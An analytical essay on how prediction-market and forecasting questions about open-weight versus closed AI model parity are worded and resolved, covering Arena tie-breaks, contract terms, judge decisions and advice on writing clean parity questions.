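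Whole-number scores make ties fairly likely, and Polymarket has gradually made them rarer. Struct's *Will Mistral have the best AI model at the end of January* still has the alphabetical rule for companies, this time with style control off. In Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17* (2026), a market on individual models, a tie went to the model whose name came first alphabetically, so "claude-opus-4-6" would have beaten "claude-opus-4-6-thinking". By May, according to Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1*, Polymarket was ordering models by rank and then by the unrounded score, so alphabetical order would almost never be needed to break a tie.

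Kalshi's usual contract pays on a named model. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* keeps a contract valid if Arena renames the model, but doesn't extend it to the model's successor. In July, September and October 2026, every model Kalshi had listed lost because an unlisted model ranked first. This is a serious weakness for a parity question, since the open-weight model most likely to take the lead is often one that nobody has announced yet. The tie-breaks don't help new models either, because older models usually have more votes.

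Kalshi's *TOPAI* requires a company to be first on only one day, but its terms use Rank (UB) and exclude ties, which makes it harder to win than it looks. On 18 November, Carbon, Argon and Muse Wonder all had rank 1, so under a literal reading no company would have qualified, even though Google had the two highest scores. To qualify, a model must lead every other model on the table by more than their combined margins of error, which is eight points when both margins are four.

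Short descriptions of a contract often omit such clauses. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* shows the 2026 edition, which in June priced OpenAI at 51%, Meta at 28% and xAI at 23%. Its rule summary requires only "a #1 ranked AI model" before January. A trader who read only the summary could easily have overestimated the chances.

DeFi Rate lists Google or Anthropic as the winner of each of Polymarket's fifteen monthly markets from August 2025 to October 2026. This is weaker evidence against open-weight developers than fifteen independent results would be, because the same model often led for several months. Still, traders didn't expect a change soon. On 24 November 2026, they gave Google a 97.25% chance of leading at the end of the month and Anthropic 1.45%, which left little more than 1% for all other companies combined, open or closed.

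### A contract on the size of the gap

Kalshi has also written a contract on the gap between two developers' scores, which is closer to what a parity forecaster wants. Under the terms in Kalshi's *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024), traders could bet on whether the difference between the best OpenAI score and the best Google score on a given date would be above, below or between chosen numbers of points. It would become a parity contract if it compared the best open-weight model with the best closed model instead, and the answer for 18 November 2026 would be 39 points.

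However, the terms don't specify whether "difference" means OpenAI's score minus Google's or the absolute difference between them. On 18 November, OpenAI's best model had 1,485 points, 41 fewer than Google's, so a bet on "below 20" would win under the first definition and lose under the second. When Kalshi wrote the contract, both companies were near the top and either might have been ahead. The best closed model has usually been ahead of the best open-weight one, but a parity contract would also have to specify how to treat the sign, because the interesting case is the one where an open-weight model takes the lead.

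How a question resolves can depend on which closed developer it names. In the same scores, Kimi K3 was two points above OpenAI's best model, though well within the margins of error. A question on whether an open-weight model would outscore OpenAI on Arena would have resolved Yes that day, but the same question about Google would have resolved No.

### One December under different rules

To see the effect of the wording, suppose that in December only two models are in contention, one open-weight and one closed, and that every score has a margin of five points.

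| Day | Open, style control on | Closed, style control on | Open, style control off | Closed, style control off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December | 1,530 | 1,527 | 1,534 | 1,539 |
| 31 December | 1,530 | 1,530 | 1,534 | 1,541 |

"Will an open-weight model be first on Arena?" then has all of these answers:

| Rule | Answer |
|---|---|
| Highest score at any time in December, style control on | Yes |
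| Highest score at any time in December, style control off | No |
| Highest score on 31 December, style control on, ties count | Yes |
| Highest score on 31 December, style control on, ties don't count | No |
| Highest score on 31 December, style control on, alphabetical tie-break against Google | Yes for DeepSeek, No for Moonshot |
| Sole holder of rank 1 at any time, style control on | No |

The last answer is No because three points is less than the margins, so both models have rank 1 throughout.

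"At any time" also gives the open-weight model more chances to appear ahead by luck. If its true score is five points below the leader's and the leader's score is already well measured, it has roughly an 18% chance of appearing ahead after 4,000 votes. More votes reduce the error, so it will probably be behind at the end of the month. An any-time question counts a temporary lead, so the forecast should be higher for that reason alone.

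Kalshi will check Arena at 10 a.m. on 31 December 2026 and Polymarket will check it at noon, so an update in between could give the two markets different winners.

### Questions about open-weight models alone

Some Manifold questions compare open-weight models only with each other. In autumn 2025, traders on *What organization will have the top OPEN model on the Text leaderboard* gave Alibaba 42%, Moonshot and DeepSeek 15% each, and everyone else 29%. The question used Arena's filter for open models if there was one. Otherwise, it counted any model not listed as "Proprietary" in the licence column. This rule avoids disputes over what "open source" means, and would have accepted Kimi K3, which has its own restrictive licence.

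An earlier copy of the question was titled *What organization will have an OPEN model top the LLM leaderboards*. Someone who read only that title could have thought the question was about parity, with an open-weight model beating all the closed ones. Both copies had the same criteria, which depended only on which open model was best.

Arena's licence column also isn't always a reliable guide to which models have open weights. Arena added K3.1 Pro to its web-development and agent tables on 23 and 24 October 2026, when Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, so a question that relied on the label could have counted a model that nobody could download. Arena labels Muse Spark 1.2 "Proprietary", although Meta published a version of it, Muse Spark Open, in October. Muse Spark 1.2 had 1,493 points in November, more than Kimi K3. If Arena tested the open version and it scored the same, the gap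 between the best open-weight and the best closed model would shrink from 39 points to 33, but the open version's extra safety training might have changed its score.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI release an open-source model that ranks in the top 35* (2025) combined two uncertain events. OpenAI had to publish the model, and the model had to reach the top 35 on Arena before October 2025, so a low forecast could have meant doubt about either. Only three people made a forecast. OpenAI published gpt-oss, and Arena added it on 13 August. By November 2026, the larger version was 227th, and more than forty of the models above it had come out before October 2025. This suggests the answer was No, although scores have changed since the deadline and the model's early Rank (UB) may have been better.

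### A gap on a saturating test

The Manifold question *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* resolves Yes if, at the end of 2026, the best open-weight model is at most 7 percentage points behind the best model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When the question was written, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 59.4% and Llama 3.1 405B 51.1%, a gap of 8.3 points.

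The question becomes easier to resolve Yes as scores approach the test's ceiling. If the best closed model gets 94% right, an open-weight model needs only 87%, although it then makes more than twice as many mistakes. One commenter noted that the question would almost always resolve Yes if models saturated the test by the end of 2026. Others considered switching to another benchmark or an average of several, but the question's creator wanted something concrete. Commenters reported gaps ranging from 4.2 points to 11.1, the latter between Grok 4 and Kimi K2, and at one point the market gave Yes a 49% chance. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how close both models will be to the ceiling.

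Arena scores have no fixed ceiling, but many everyday prompts are too easy to show which of two strong models is better. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate table based on the hardest 5.5% of its prompts, which it says distinguishes models more sharply. A parity question based on that table might well resolve later than one based on the overall table.

### Llama 4 and the choice of what to submit

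Developers can influence their rank on Arena by choosing which version of a model it tests. The clearest case is Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta advertised second place on Arena, but an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that rank. The downloadable version later ranked around 30th, and by November 2026 it was 260th.

That second place would have been enough for a Yes under the wording of Polymarket's top-three market if the judge had accepted the experimental version as an open-source model. That version was part of an open-weight family and had an open-weight name, but Meta hadn't published its weights.

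Before the release, Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result through luck, even if the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants and a margin of error of ten points on each score, the highest score will be about ten points too high on average, which is a quarter of the present gap between open-weight and closed models. Only a few developers could test on this scale, and most of them make closed models. Arena also showed closed models to voters more often, which gave their developers more data on what voters like.

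Willison (2025) collected the criticism that followed and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying that Meta would "index primarily on the products" instead. If a developer stops tuning its models for Arena, they may drop in the ranking without getting worse. Something like this could partly explain why OpenAI is 23rd on Arena but near the top of other indexes.

In September 2025, Arena began marking a model's score as preliminary if the model had been tested anonymously before its release. The mark stays until enough new votes come in. Careful readers can allow for this, but none of the contracts above excludes preliminary scores. Private testing also gives some people advance knowledge of the result. Kalshi bars employees of the organisation behind the leaderboard and anyone with material non-public information from trading on TOPAI.

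### When the leaderboard itself changes

Arena revises old scores as well as adding new ones. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with suspicious voting patterns, and in January 2026 it rebuilt its data processing, which changed scores most for models with few votes. In May 2026 it started counting votes from a new source, and over the following month it added older votes of the same kind. In July it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its specialised tables, using only votes from July onward.

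A later revision can therefore erase a lead that a model had on the day, or create one that nobody saw at the time. Kalshi's terms exclude any revision made after a contract expires. Without such a clause, the judge of an any-time question has to decide whether to trust an old screenshot or the revised record.

Questions about fixed scores are even more exposed to changes in the leaderboard. The Bradley–Terry model only determines differences between models' scores, so Arena could add 20 points to every score without changing any predictions. Accrue's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026* describes a market that such a shift would settle immediately, since Carbon was only 11 points short in late November. The shift wouldn't affect a contract on the gap between two models, but a change in the tests, like the October rebuild of the Artificial Analysis index, still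 could.

The leaderboard's name has changed too, from LMSYS Chatbot Arena to LMArena and then to Arena, and several contracts still use an old one. The rules of Manifold's question explicitly allow a successor under a new name or address. If the site closes permanently, Polymarket's December 2026 market resolves to "Other", which would pay people who had bet on an unlisted company.

### What is open in late 2026

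The GPQA question compares open-weight models directly with the frontier and runs to the end of 2026. The closest equivalent on Arena, Struct's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31*, is about nationality. It resolves yes if a Chinese company has the highest score at any point up to the end of the year, with style control off. The market has $25,000 in volume and about $8,000 of liquidity, which is too little for its price to be a reliable probability.

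It is also an imperfect substitute for a question about open-weight models, because a closed model from Alibaba, Baidu or ByteDance would resolve it Yes, while an open-weight one from Mistral or Meta wouldn't. In November the difference would have been small because the highest-scoring Chinese model, Kimi K3, was open-weight. But Alibaba's best closed model was only three points lower. To estimate the chance for open-weight models from the market price, a forecaster should subtract the chance that a closed Chinese model gets there first and add the chance that an open-weight model from elsewhere does.

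An earlier version, in Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*, drew ten times as much trading, and a tie for first place counted. Chinese models had reached the top five on broad leaderboards by July, according to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, but it was still unclear whether one would reach first place.

State of AI predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake the American-dominated frontier on "a major leaderboard", such as LMArena or Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3's lead on Arena's front-end coding table that month might already qualify, depending on whether "a major leaderboard" includes a single one of Arena's many tables.

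## Questions settled by a definition, a report or a judge

Some questions about open-weight models can be settled by a leaderboard score, but many others depend on the meaning of a word such as "frontier" or "win", on news reports, or on one person's opinion. Anyone using the outcomes of these other questions as a track record has to know who decided each one and on what grounds.

### Metaculus on "frontier" open-source models

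In October 2023, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users whether there would be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1 of 2024, 2025, 2026 and 2028. The question belongs to a series described in Metaculus' *Effective Institutions Project* (2023), with topics drawn from the newsletter of a group that tries to improve how powerful institutions make decisions. The 2024 part resolved No, the 2025 part resolved Yes, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 part.

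Few forecasters were wrong about the 2024 part of Metaculus' *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, which resolved No. The community's baseline score for that part was 91.8. This score is 100 × (1 + log₂ *p*), where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened, so a steady forecast of about 94% for No would have scored the same. The 2025 part resolved Yes, although the community had put the chance at only 15% on 27 December 2024. A user who had forecast 15% throughout would have scored about −174.

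The date was only five days away by then, so most of the uncertainty can't have been about future models. Either forecasters hadn't updated their forecasts, or they didn't know how Metaculus would interpret "frontier". The best open-weight model was DeepSeek-V3, which was roughly level with GPT-4o from the previous May. OpenAI had already released o1, and the first open-weight model to come close to it, DeepSeek's R1, didn't appear until 20 January. The Yes resolution therefore almost certainly depended on a looser meaning of "frontier" than parity with the best closed model, so it isn't good evidence that open-weight models had caught up by New Year's Day. The 15% doesn't show that forecasters underestimated the models either, because they may have judged the models correctly but expected a stricter definition of "frontier".

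The wording would have mattered less if the date had been three or four weeks later. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In the next 12 months, will a large language model built by* (2024) asked whether a Chinese model would reach Arena's top three. It was meant to run for a year from October 2024 but closed on 23 January 2025, three days after R1's release, which suggests that a Chinese model had already reached the top three.

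Metaculus had annulled the 2026 part by autumn 2025, so the decision can't have reflected how models compared on 1 January 2026 and shouldn't be counted as a No. The 2028 part, which stood at 30% in December 2024, could also be annulled. Because Metaculus doesn't score annulled forecasts, a user should enter the chance of Yes assuming the question isn't annulled. If she thinks Yes has a 40% chance, No 30% and annulment 30%, she should enter 40/70, or 57%. Readers shouldn't take that 57% as her probability that a frontier open-source model will exist and be recognised as one.

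Some annulments are routine. Metaculus also ran a conditional pair, in which forecasters give one probability if another event happens and one if it doesn't, and Metaculus annuls the half whose condition isn't met. Here the other event was an AI winning a coding competition in 2024. The 18 forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model at 20% in both halves, so they evidently thought the competition had no bearing on it. No AI won, so the half conditional on a win was annulled, and the other half resolved Yes.

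### LeCun's "unbeatable" models

On 14 October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote: "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* was about this claim, with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, as the judge. It would resolve Yes if, at the end of 2025, open-source models were "decisively" more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones. Open models would meet that standard if they filled the leaderboards, with the successors to GPT-4 and Claude far behind, or if they received most business spending on running AI models. If the result was hard to judge, the market would resolve No.

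The market attracted 403 traders. It stood at 3% in September 2025 and resolved No.

Traders argued about whether the criteria fitted the question. One thought a price of 1% was "kinda wild" because the criteria mentioned cost-efficiency and Kimi K2 Thinking matched the best closed models at about a quarter of the cost. Earlier in the year, another had argued that R1 was the best model for its price. A third pointed out that this satisfied neither of the two tests. The second trader conceded this, but complained that the question was designed to resolve No even if open models met its spirit.

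A strict leaderboard test suits a word as strong as "unbeatable", but the complaint is right about the spending test. Spending is a bad measure of cost-efficiency because lower prices reduce a model's share of it. If open-weight models cost a quarter as much per token as closed ones, they need four times as many tokens to attract the same spending, or 80% of all tokens. At a tenth of the price, they need 91%. Spending figures are also hard to find. A trader who believed that almost every product in China ran on DeepSeek asked how anyone could count spending spread over so many companies' own machines. Under these rules, the question resolved No if the data was missing.

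The outcome rules out open-weight dominance at the end of 2025, which hardly anyone expected by then. The question would have resolved No whether open-weight models had exactly tied closed ones or lagged them by two years, so the result gives almost no information about the size of the gap.

The judge also had to decide what "open source" meant. When a trader asked whether Llama's restrictive licence would disqualify it, the creator said that widely available models would probably count. That reading is sensible for a parity question, but the creator gave it in July 2025, long after betting had started.

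### "Winning" by share of tokens

Manifold's *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?* had even looser criteria. It covered "total output, real-world use, plus prestige", where prestige meant that open laboratories attracted the best talent. The judge could draw on comments, search trends and the mood on Twitter. The market would resolve to a percentage rather than Yes or No, and each Yes share would pay that fraction of its full value. The creator thought that the market would have resolved to 70% to 80% for 2022.

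The Manifold market stood at 36% in August 2025. When it was due to be settled, the user who might have decided the result had 20,000 mana (play money) at stake and left the decision to others. Another user, ian, turned to a report by OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. Open-weight models accounted for about 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter. He subtracted five points for their lower prestige and suggested 25%, and another user, shankypanky, reported that the market had been settled at 25%.

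The trader BionicD0LPH1N objected that OpenRouter's customers weren't a fair sample, because the big closed developers sell most of their tokens directly. OpenRouter handled about 137 trillion tokens in 2025. According to figures the trader found, OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion a day, or about 3,100 trillion over the year, and Google processed nearly 1,000 trillion in one month.

The objection to the sample is sound, but the new calculation has its own bias. The open-weight share of OpenRouter's total, 30%, is 41 trillion tokens, which falls to 1.3% of the combined total when OpenAI's API is added. This compares open-weight tokens on one service with closed tokens almost everywhere. It omits DeepSeek's own app, cloud companies that host open-weight models, and businesses that run downloaded models on their own machines. The true share is probably between 1% and 30%, and nobody in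 the discussion had the data to narrow that range.

ian accepted the objection and announced 5%, then changed his mind again and resolved the market to its own price, 7%. For someone with 1,000 Yes shares, the three decisions were worth 250, 50 and 70 mana. Resolving to the market price avoids an arbitrary number, but it is circular. Traders had set the price partly by guessing what the judge would do, so the 7% isn't an independent measurement of how well open-weight models were doing. It can't serve as a data point in a history of parity questions.

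A similar market on whether open-source AI will win through 2028 stood at 32% in March 2026, two months after this one closed at 7%. The difference could mean that traders expect open-weight models to gain ground, or only that they expect a different judge to be more generous. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggested that a "resolution council" could settle questions with no obvious source for the answer. Manifold's users formed something like one in the comments, but only after the market had ended.

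### Carlini's question about the delay

In *You should forecast the future of AI*, computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) published about 30 questions for readers to answer, because he thought confident opinions about AI were usually too vague to refute. For half the questions, readers had to give a range they were 90% sure would contain the answer. One question was how long the delay would be between the best closed model and its open-weight equivalent, in 2027 and in 2030.

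Manifold users copied the question into two markets. Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* covers 2027, and a second Manifold market covers 2030:

| Delay | Chance in 2027 | Chance in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 months | 82% | 85% |
| Above 2 months | 72% | 81% |
| Above 6 months | 50% | 76% |
| Above 12 months | 26% | 70% |
| Above 24 months | 6% | 62% |
| Above 48 months | 2% | 6% |
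| Expected delay | 9.3 months | 21.6 months |

The first row also implies an 18% chance of parity, meaning no delay, in 2027 and a 15% chance in 2030. But only two people had traded on the first market and five on the second, so these numbers are little more than a few individuals' opinions.

The question is better than most. It covers any downloadable model, whatever the licence, and counts a closed model only once a broad audience can use it, which excludes systems like Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also measures the time between releases, so the answer doesn't grow before the next open-weight model comes out.

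Its weak point is the word "matched". The judge has to find the earliest closed model that matched the best open-weight one, which suggests that the closed model must score at least as high. But the definition of "matched" requires "the AI system" to average at least as high as the closed model. The first reading measures the delay from the first closed model above the open-weight one, and the second measures it from the last closed leader that the open-weight model beat. For Kimi K2.6 on Epoch AI's index, the first gives a delay of five months and the second more than eight, so in a case like this the choice of reading would decide every bet on "above 6 months".

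Another of the question's rules is to use the earliest date if several open models improve on each other "only very marginally". K2.6 scored 1.7 points more than GLM-5.1, and a judge could decide either way whether that is marginal. Using GLM-5.1's release date, which was 13 days earlier, would shorten the five months to 4.6.

The models have to match on their average score over "a diverse range of benchmarks", but the question doesn't include a list of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and eight months behind on CAISI's tests, and either collection could count as diverse. A plain average also depends on how many tests of each kind the judge includes. In Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points on a test of computer tasks and lost by 26.4 on one of hard exam questions. Astra has the higher average if the judge includes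 one test of each kind, but K3.1 Pro would overtake it if there were four computer tests with similar results for each exam.

The question also needs a rule for when an open-weight model leads outright. No closed model has matched it yet, so the delay has no starting date. Presumably a judge would call the delay zero. "In 2027" could also mean 1 January, 31 December or any day in between, and the choice could change the answer because a new open-weight leader appears roughly every two months.

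Carlini also offers a baseline, a two-year delay from GPT-4 to Llama 3 405B. By his own rule the delay was 16 months, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. Two years is about right only if the delay is measured from when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, in the summer of 2022. A forecaster who started from 24 months would have used an estimate 50% too long under that rule. One trader on the 2027 market called a delay of 24 months or more "almost mathematically impossible" after R1. That is too strong, since closed models could still widen their lead, but it makes the 62% in the 2030 market look odd.

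Carlini (2025) found in a follow-up, *AI forecasting retrospective*, that his readers' ranges were far too narrow. Everyone had claimed 90% confidence, but on a question about programming contests the ranges overlapped so little that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them. He saw the same overconfidence on every question. For the delay between closed and open-weight models, a range of two to ten months would cover only the disagreement among estimates of today's gap. A well-calibrated 90% range for 2027 has to be wider, and it should include zero.

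### A gap of "at least one year"

The Manifold market *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* runs to 2030 and has stood at about 75%. The claim comes from a post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, connected with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that he helped write. The market has no resolution criteria beyond its title.

The word "remain" is a problem because the trader moozooh reviewed the history and found no gap longer than eight months since the middle of 2023. By that count, Llama 2 matched GPT-3.5 after about eight months, Llama 3.1 405B matched an early GPT-4 Turbo after about eight, and R1 matched o1 after four and a half. Some of these pairings are generous to the open models, and other methods give a lag of 14 months for GPT-4 itself. But moozooh is clearly right that the usual estimates for 2025 and 2026 are below a year.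 Even private tests put the lag at eight to ten months.

If "remain" means that the gap must be a year or more throughout, the market should already have resolved No. If it means that the gap must be a year or more in 2030, 75% is an ordinary, fairly pessimistic forecast. The market could also resolve according to whatever Alexander himself believes, a possibility moozooh raised. We can't tell from the price which of these the 16 traders had in mind.

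The premise may be out of date. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like "AI 2027" Don't Include Open Source AI* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the gap was about one year, and uses it to argue that the gap was closing. By October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at about three months.

Another trader, mitchellreynolds, took the year as a rough way of saying that open-weight and closed models wouldn't be trading the lead every other month. They pointed out that closed developers use their models internally for months before release, which could bring the real gap closer to a year. They suggested asking instead whether the best open model would surpass the best closed one, and expected any lead to be brief.

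A question can exclude brief leads by setting a minimum length. FutureSearch's *Open weight LLM overtaking closed weight* requires an open-weight lead of 91 days in 2027 and puts the chance at 13%. It notes that no open-weight model has ever held outright first place on the broad composite indices. On Epoch's index, an open-weight model would have to lead for about as long as any model has since GPT-4, unless several models' time can be combined. The chance of a one-day lead could therefore be much higher than 13%.

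Forecasts in essays also need someone to judge them later. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted "far more divergence" between closed and open models, because the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's major predictions and calls only this one clearly wrong, wording it as a prediction that open-source models would fade. They haven't faded, but it is less clear whether open and closed models have diverged. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model in the summer of 2024, shortly after the essay came out, and open-weight models trailed by four to six months in early 2026. The gap grew between those dates, so someone who graded the word "divergence" could give the essay partial credit. The scorecard helpfully sets out in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

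### Beating a named closed model

A question that names a closed model avoids the argument over what the frontier is, but it tests only a fixed level of ability. In September 2023, Metaculus' *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (2023) asked whether a model as good as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before 2025. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* was similar but had a 2027 deadline. Both resolved Yes, with the community forecast at 99%. The second had already resolved by late December 2024, when the Metaculus forecast for a frontier open-source model was 15%. The 99% and 15% forecasts are compatible because GPT-4 was no longer near the frontier.

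Naming the model doesn't decide which tests count. Manifold's *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* required a win on "at least X" major benchmarks, with X to be filled in later, plus a consensus among researchers. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* was much more exact. Meta's model had to beat GPT-4's average on three benchmarks, but Meta never reported one of them for Llama 3.1 405B:

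| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 95.3% | Not reported |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4% | 88.6% |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | 96.9% |

The creator left out HellaSwag, citing possible contamination (test questions in the training data), and resolved Yes based on the other two scores and Llama's higher Arena rating. This departed from the written rules, but Yes was probably the right answer. Llama was 2.8 points ahead in total on the two reported tests, so any HellaSwag score above 92.5% would have given it the higher average. GPT-4's prompts included a few worked examples and Llama's did not, which if anything made Llama's task harder.

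Changing the rules after people have bet does more harm. The title of the Manifold market *By the end of Q1 2025 will an open source model beat* included "OpenAI's o1 model". The creator later specified that the open model had to beat o1-preview, the weaker early version, and called this a clarification. A trader who had bet on the full o1 replied that o1-preview was a different model, and another wanted the market cancelled and replaced. The first criteria also required a win on any two recognised benchmarks. After a trader pointed out that Llama 3.1 405B already had two, the creator decided to count only benchmarks on which OpenAI's model led.

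The choice between the two versions of o1 could easily have decided how the market resolved. R1 beat o1-preview by wide margins on two benchmarks, AIME and Codeforces. It beat the December version of o1 narrowly on AIME but lost to it on Codeforces, so the judge would have had to find a second win on another benchmark.

Manifold's *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* is even easier to satisfy. It resolves yes if an open-weight model released before the end of 2026 is clearly better overall than Claude Opus 4.5, or beats it in "at least one major benchmark category" where Opus 4.5 led when the question was written. The market probability was 75% after six people had traded and 86% after fourteen.

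One win is a low bar when there are many categories. If an open-weight model had only a 20% chance of winning in each of five unrelated categories, it would have a 67% chance of winning at least one. Overlap between real categories lowers that chance, but having several open-weight models raises it. Based on the measurements available in December 2026, this question should resolve Yes. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 had matched Opus 4.5 on coding and research agents by April, and stronger open-weight models have followed. A Yes would confirm that open-weight models took about a year or less to pass a closed model from November 2025 in some respect, but not that they had reached parity with Claude Fable 5.2.

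Forecasts about when a model will reach a certain "level" are hard to compare. In April 2026, the forecasting group Sentinel's average forecast for the arrival of an open-source model with "Mythos-level" capabilities was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. Later it gave a 73% chance that a Chinese "Fable-level" model would exist by March 2027, defining that as an ECI score of at least 160. A reader asked whether the April question had set a lower bar or the forecasters had changed their minds. It may be neither, because the second forecast also counts closed Chinese models and replaces a vague comparison with a number. A revision could also put Fable 5 itself below that number, since it scores only 161.0 and Epoch's revisions have moved other models' scores by more than a point.

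### Questions about the signposts

Traders have also bet on events that might come before parity. The most popular bet, with $315,000 in trades, was on whether OpenAI would publish a model's weights. Under the Polymarket rules in Accrue's *Will OpenAI release an open source model in 2025?*, a reasoning model would count, as would a language model "as advanced as GPT-3", which dates from 2020, but image and speech models would not. "A consensus of credible reporting" would decide the outcome.

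News reports are a good enough source here, because thousands of people can check whether a file is available to download. They would be a poor source for a claim about parity, because reporters often repeat a company's own benchmark results. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, which plainly met the conditions. But GPT-3 was such a low bar that the contract tested only whether OpenAI was willing to release weights. On ECI, gpt-oss scored below Alibaba's Qwen3, an open-weight model released in July. The Yes resolution was therefore no reason to raise a forecast of parity, even though the model came from OpenAI.

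Manifold's *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* used nearly the same conditions but required a language model to be "better than" GPT-3. In July 2025, the markets in Manifold's *What will be true of OpenAI's open-weight model?* showed an 88% chance of a new open-weight language model before September and an 84% chance that OpenAI would release weights by the end of the year. If both use the same definition, a release by the end of the year can't be less likely than one before September. Small inconsistencies like this are common in play-money markets and are a reason not to give much weight to differences of a few points.

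The State of AI Report's prediction that a major laboratory would return to open-sourcing frontier models "to win over the current US administration" is much harder to settle. It traded at 15% on Manifold in March 2026. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October might count as a return to open-sourcing frontier models, although Meta already had better models that it kept closed. The motive is hard to establish because a company can have several reasons for a release and needn't disclose any of them. The State of AI Report grades its own predictions each year, and grading this one would require a judgment about why Meta released the model.

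Questions about training compute concern a quantity that doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but measurements of it are uncertain. In Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude*, forecasters predict when the public will be able to download models trained with various multiples of GPT-4's compute. In January 2025, its seven forecasters gave a median of August 2027 for one of those multiples, with the middle half of their probability between August 2026 and November 2028. Ten times GPT-4's compute would be about 2.1e26 FLOP, and the largest open run in Epoch's May 2026 table, Llama 3.1 405B, used less than a fifth of that. If a new run came close to the threshold, the answer would depend on whose estimate the judge accepted, because Epoch's less certain figures can be off by a factor of ten.

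Naming an estimator removes that choice. One item in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to* depends on whether Epoch AI estimates that a training run used more than 5e27 FLOP, ten times its figure for Grok 4. But Epoch's May table had no compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, so the item could resolve No for lack of an estimate, even if a developer had carried out such a run.

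Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) had the same weakness. It concerned a training run of at least 1e26 FLOP before 2026, and the last community forecast was 90%. By Epoch's central estimates, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4 had all passed that size by summer 2025, but the question required the government to say so. A 2023 executive order had made developers report runs above that threshold. The next administration revoked it in January 2025, which may have left no official with a reason to make the finding. Metaculus annulled the question, so forecasters who had been right about the training runs received no credit.

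## Writing a parity question that resolves cleanly

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend a test that they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. A question is badly worded if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future still couldn't give a definite answer. "Will open-weight models catch up in 2027?" fails this test because she would need to know which models, on what measure and for how long. The question writer has to specify these before anyone forecasts, since changing them later changes the question people have already answered.

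### The choices, in order

The question writer first has to choose whether parity means that open-weight models lead closed ones, trail them by a short time, or reach a fixed level of ability. Taking the lead is closest to what most people mean by catching up, but that question would resolve No whether open-weight models were one month behind or two years behind. If a writer can include only one question, it is usually best to ask how long the lag is, because every possible answer is informative.

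A parity question should count open-weight models under any licence, since licence terms don't affect what a model can do. In its May 2026 table, Epoch AI sorts open weights into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial. The resolution criteria should name all three categories as acceptable and avoid the term "open source".

Deciding which models count, and from when, takes more care. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so an open-weight model should count from the day anyone can download it. For closed models, the question could use the rule in Kalshi's *MODELRELEASE* contract, which counts a release to only some paying members but not a closed beta. Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models should also count if people can download them. Systems that combine several models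 should not, because their scores may depend on a closed component. The question writer also has to decide how to treat hosted versions, such as the hosted Qwen 3.5 Plus in Epoch's table, which may not behave exactly like the downloadable files.

The question should also specify the measure and its version. ECI is a reasonable measure of general ability. It currently draws on 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. But Epoch revises old scores and has changed its method. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian fit with 90% credible intervals, whereas the May estimate of the lag used bootstrapping. The criteria should therefore name one edition and use it for every day of the period. That edition should come out some time after the period ends, because new models often have no score at first. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April, still had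 no score in the late-May table.

A time lag is safer than a score gap if the scale might change. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the scale's two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, may be revisited. Stretching the scale would change every gap in points, but a lag depends only on the order of the scores and the release dates. However, if closed developers pause, the score gap can shrink while the lag stays the same.

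The average lag over a period is a better test than the lag on a single date, and both are better than parity "at any time", which a brief or lucky lead can satisfy. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, the lag fell from 285 days on 26 January to 173 the next day, when Kimi K2.5 came out. An average also reduces the effect of errors in the source. GLM-5.1 has no access label in the May table, and a judge who left it out would measure a lag of 251 days on 15 April instead of 148, but the half-year average would change by only seven days.

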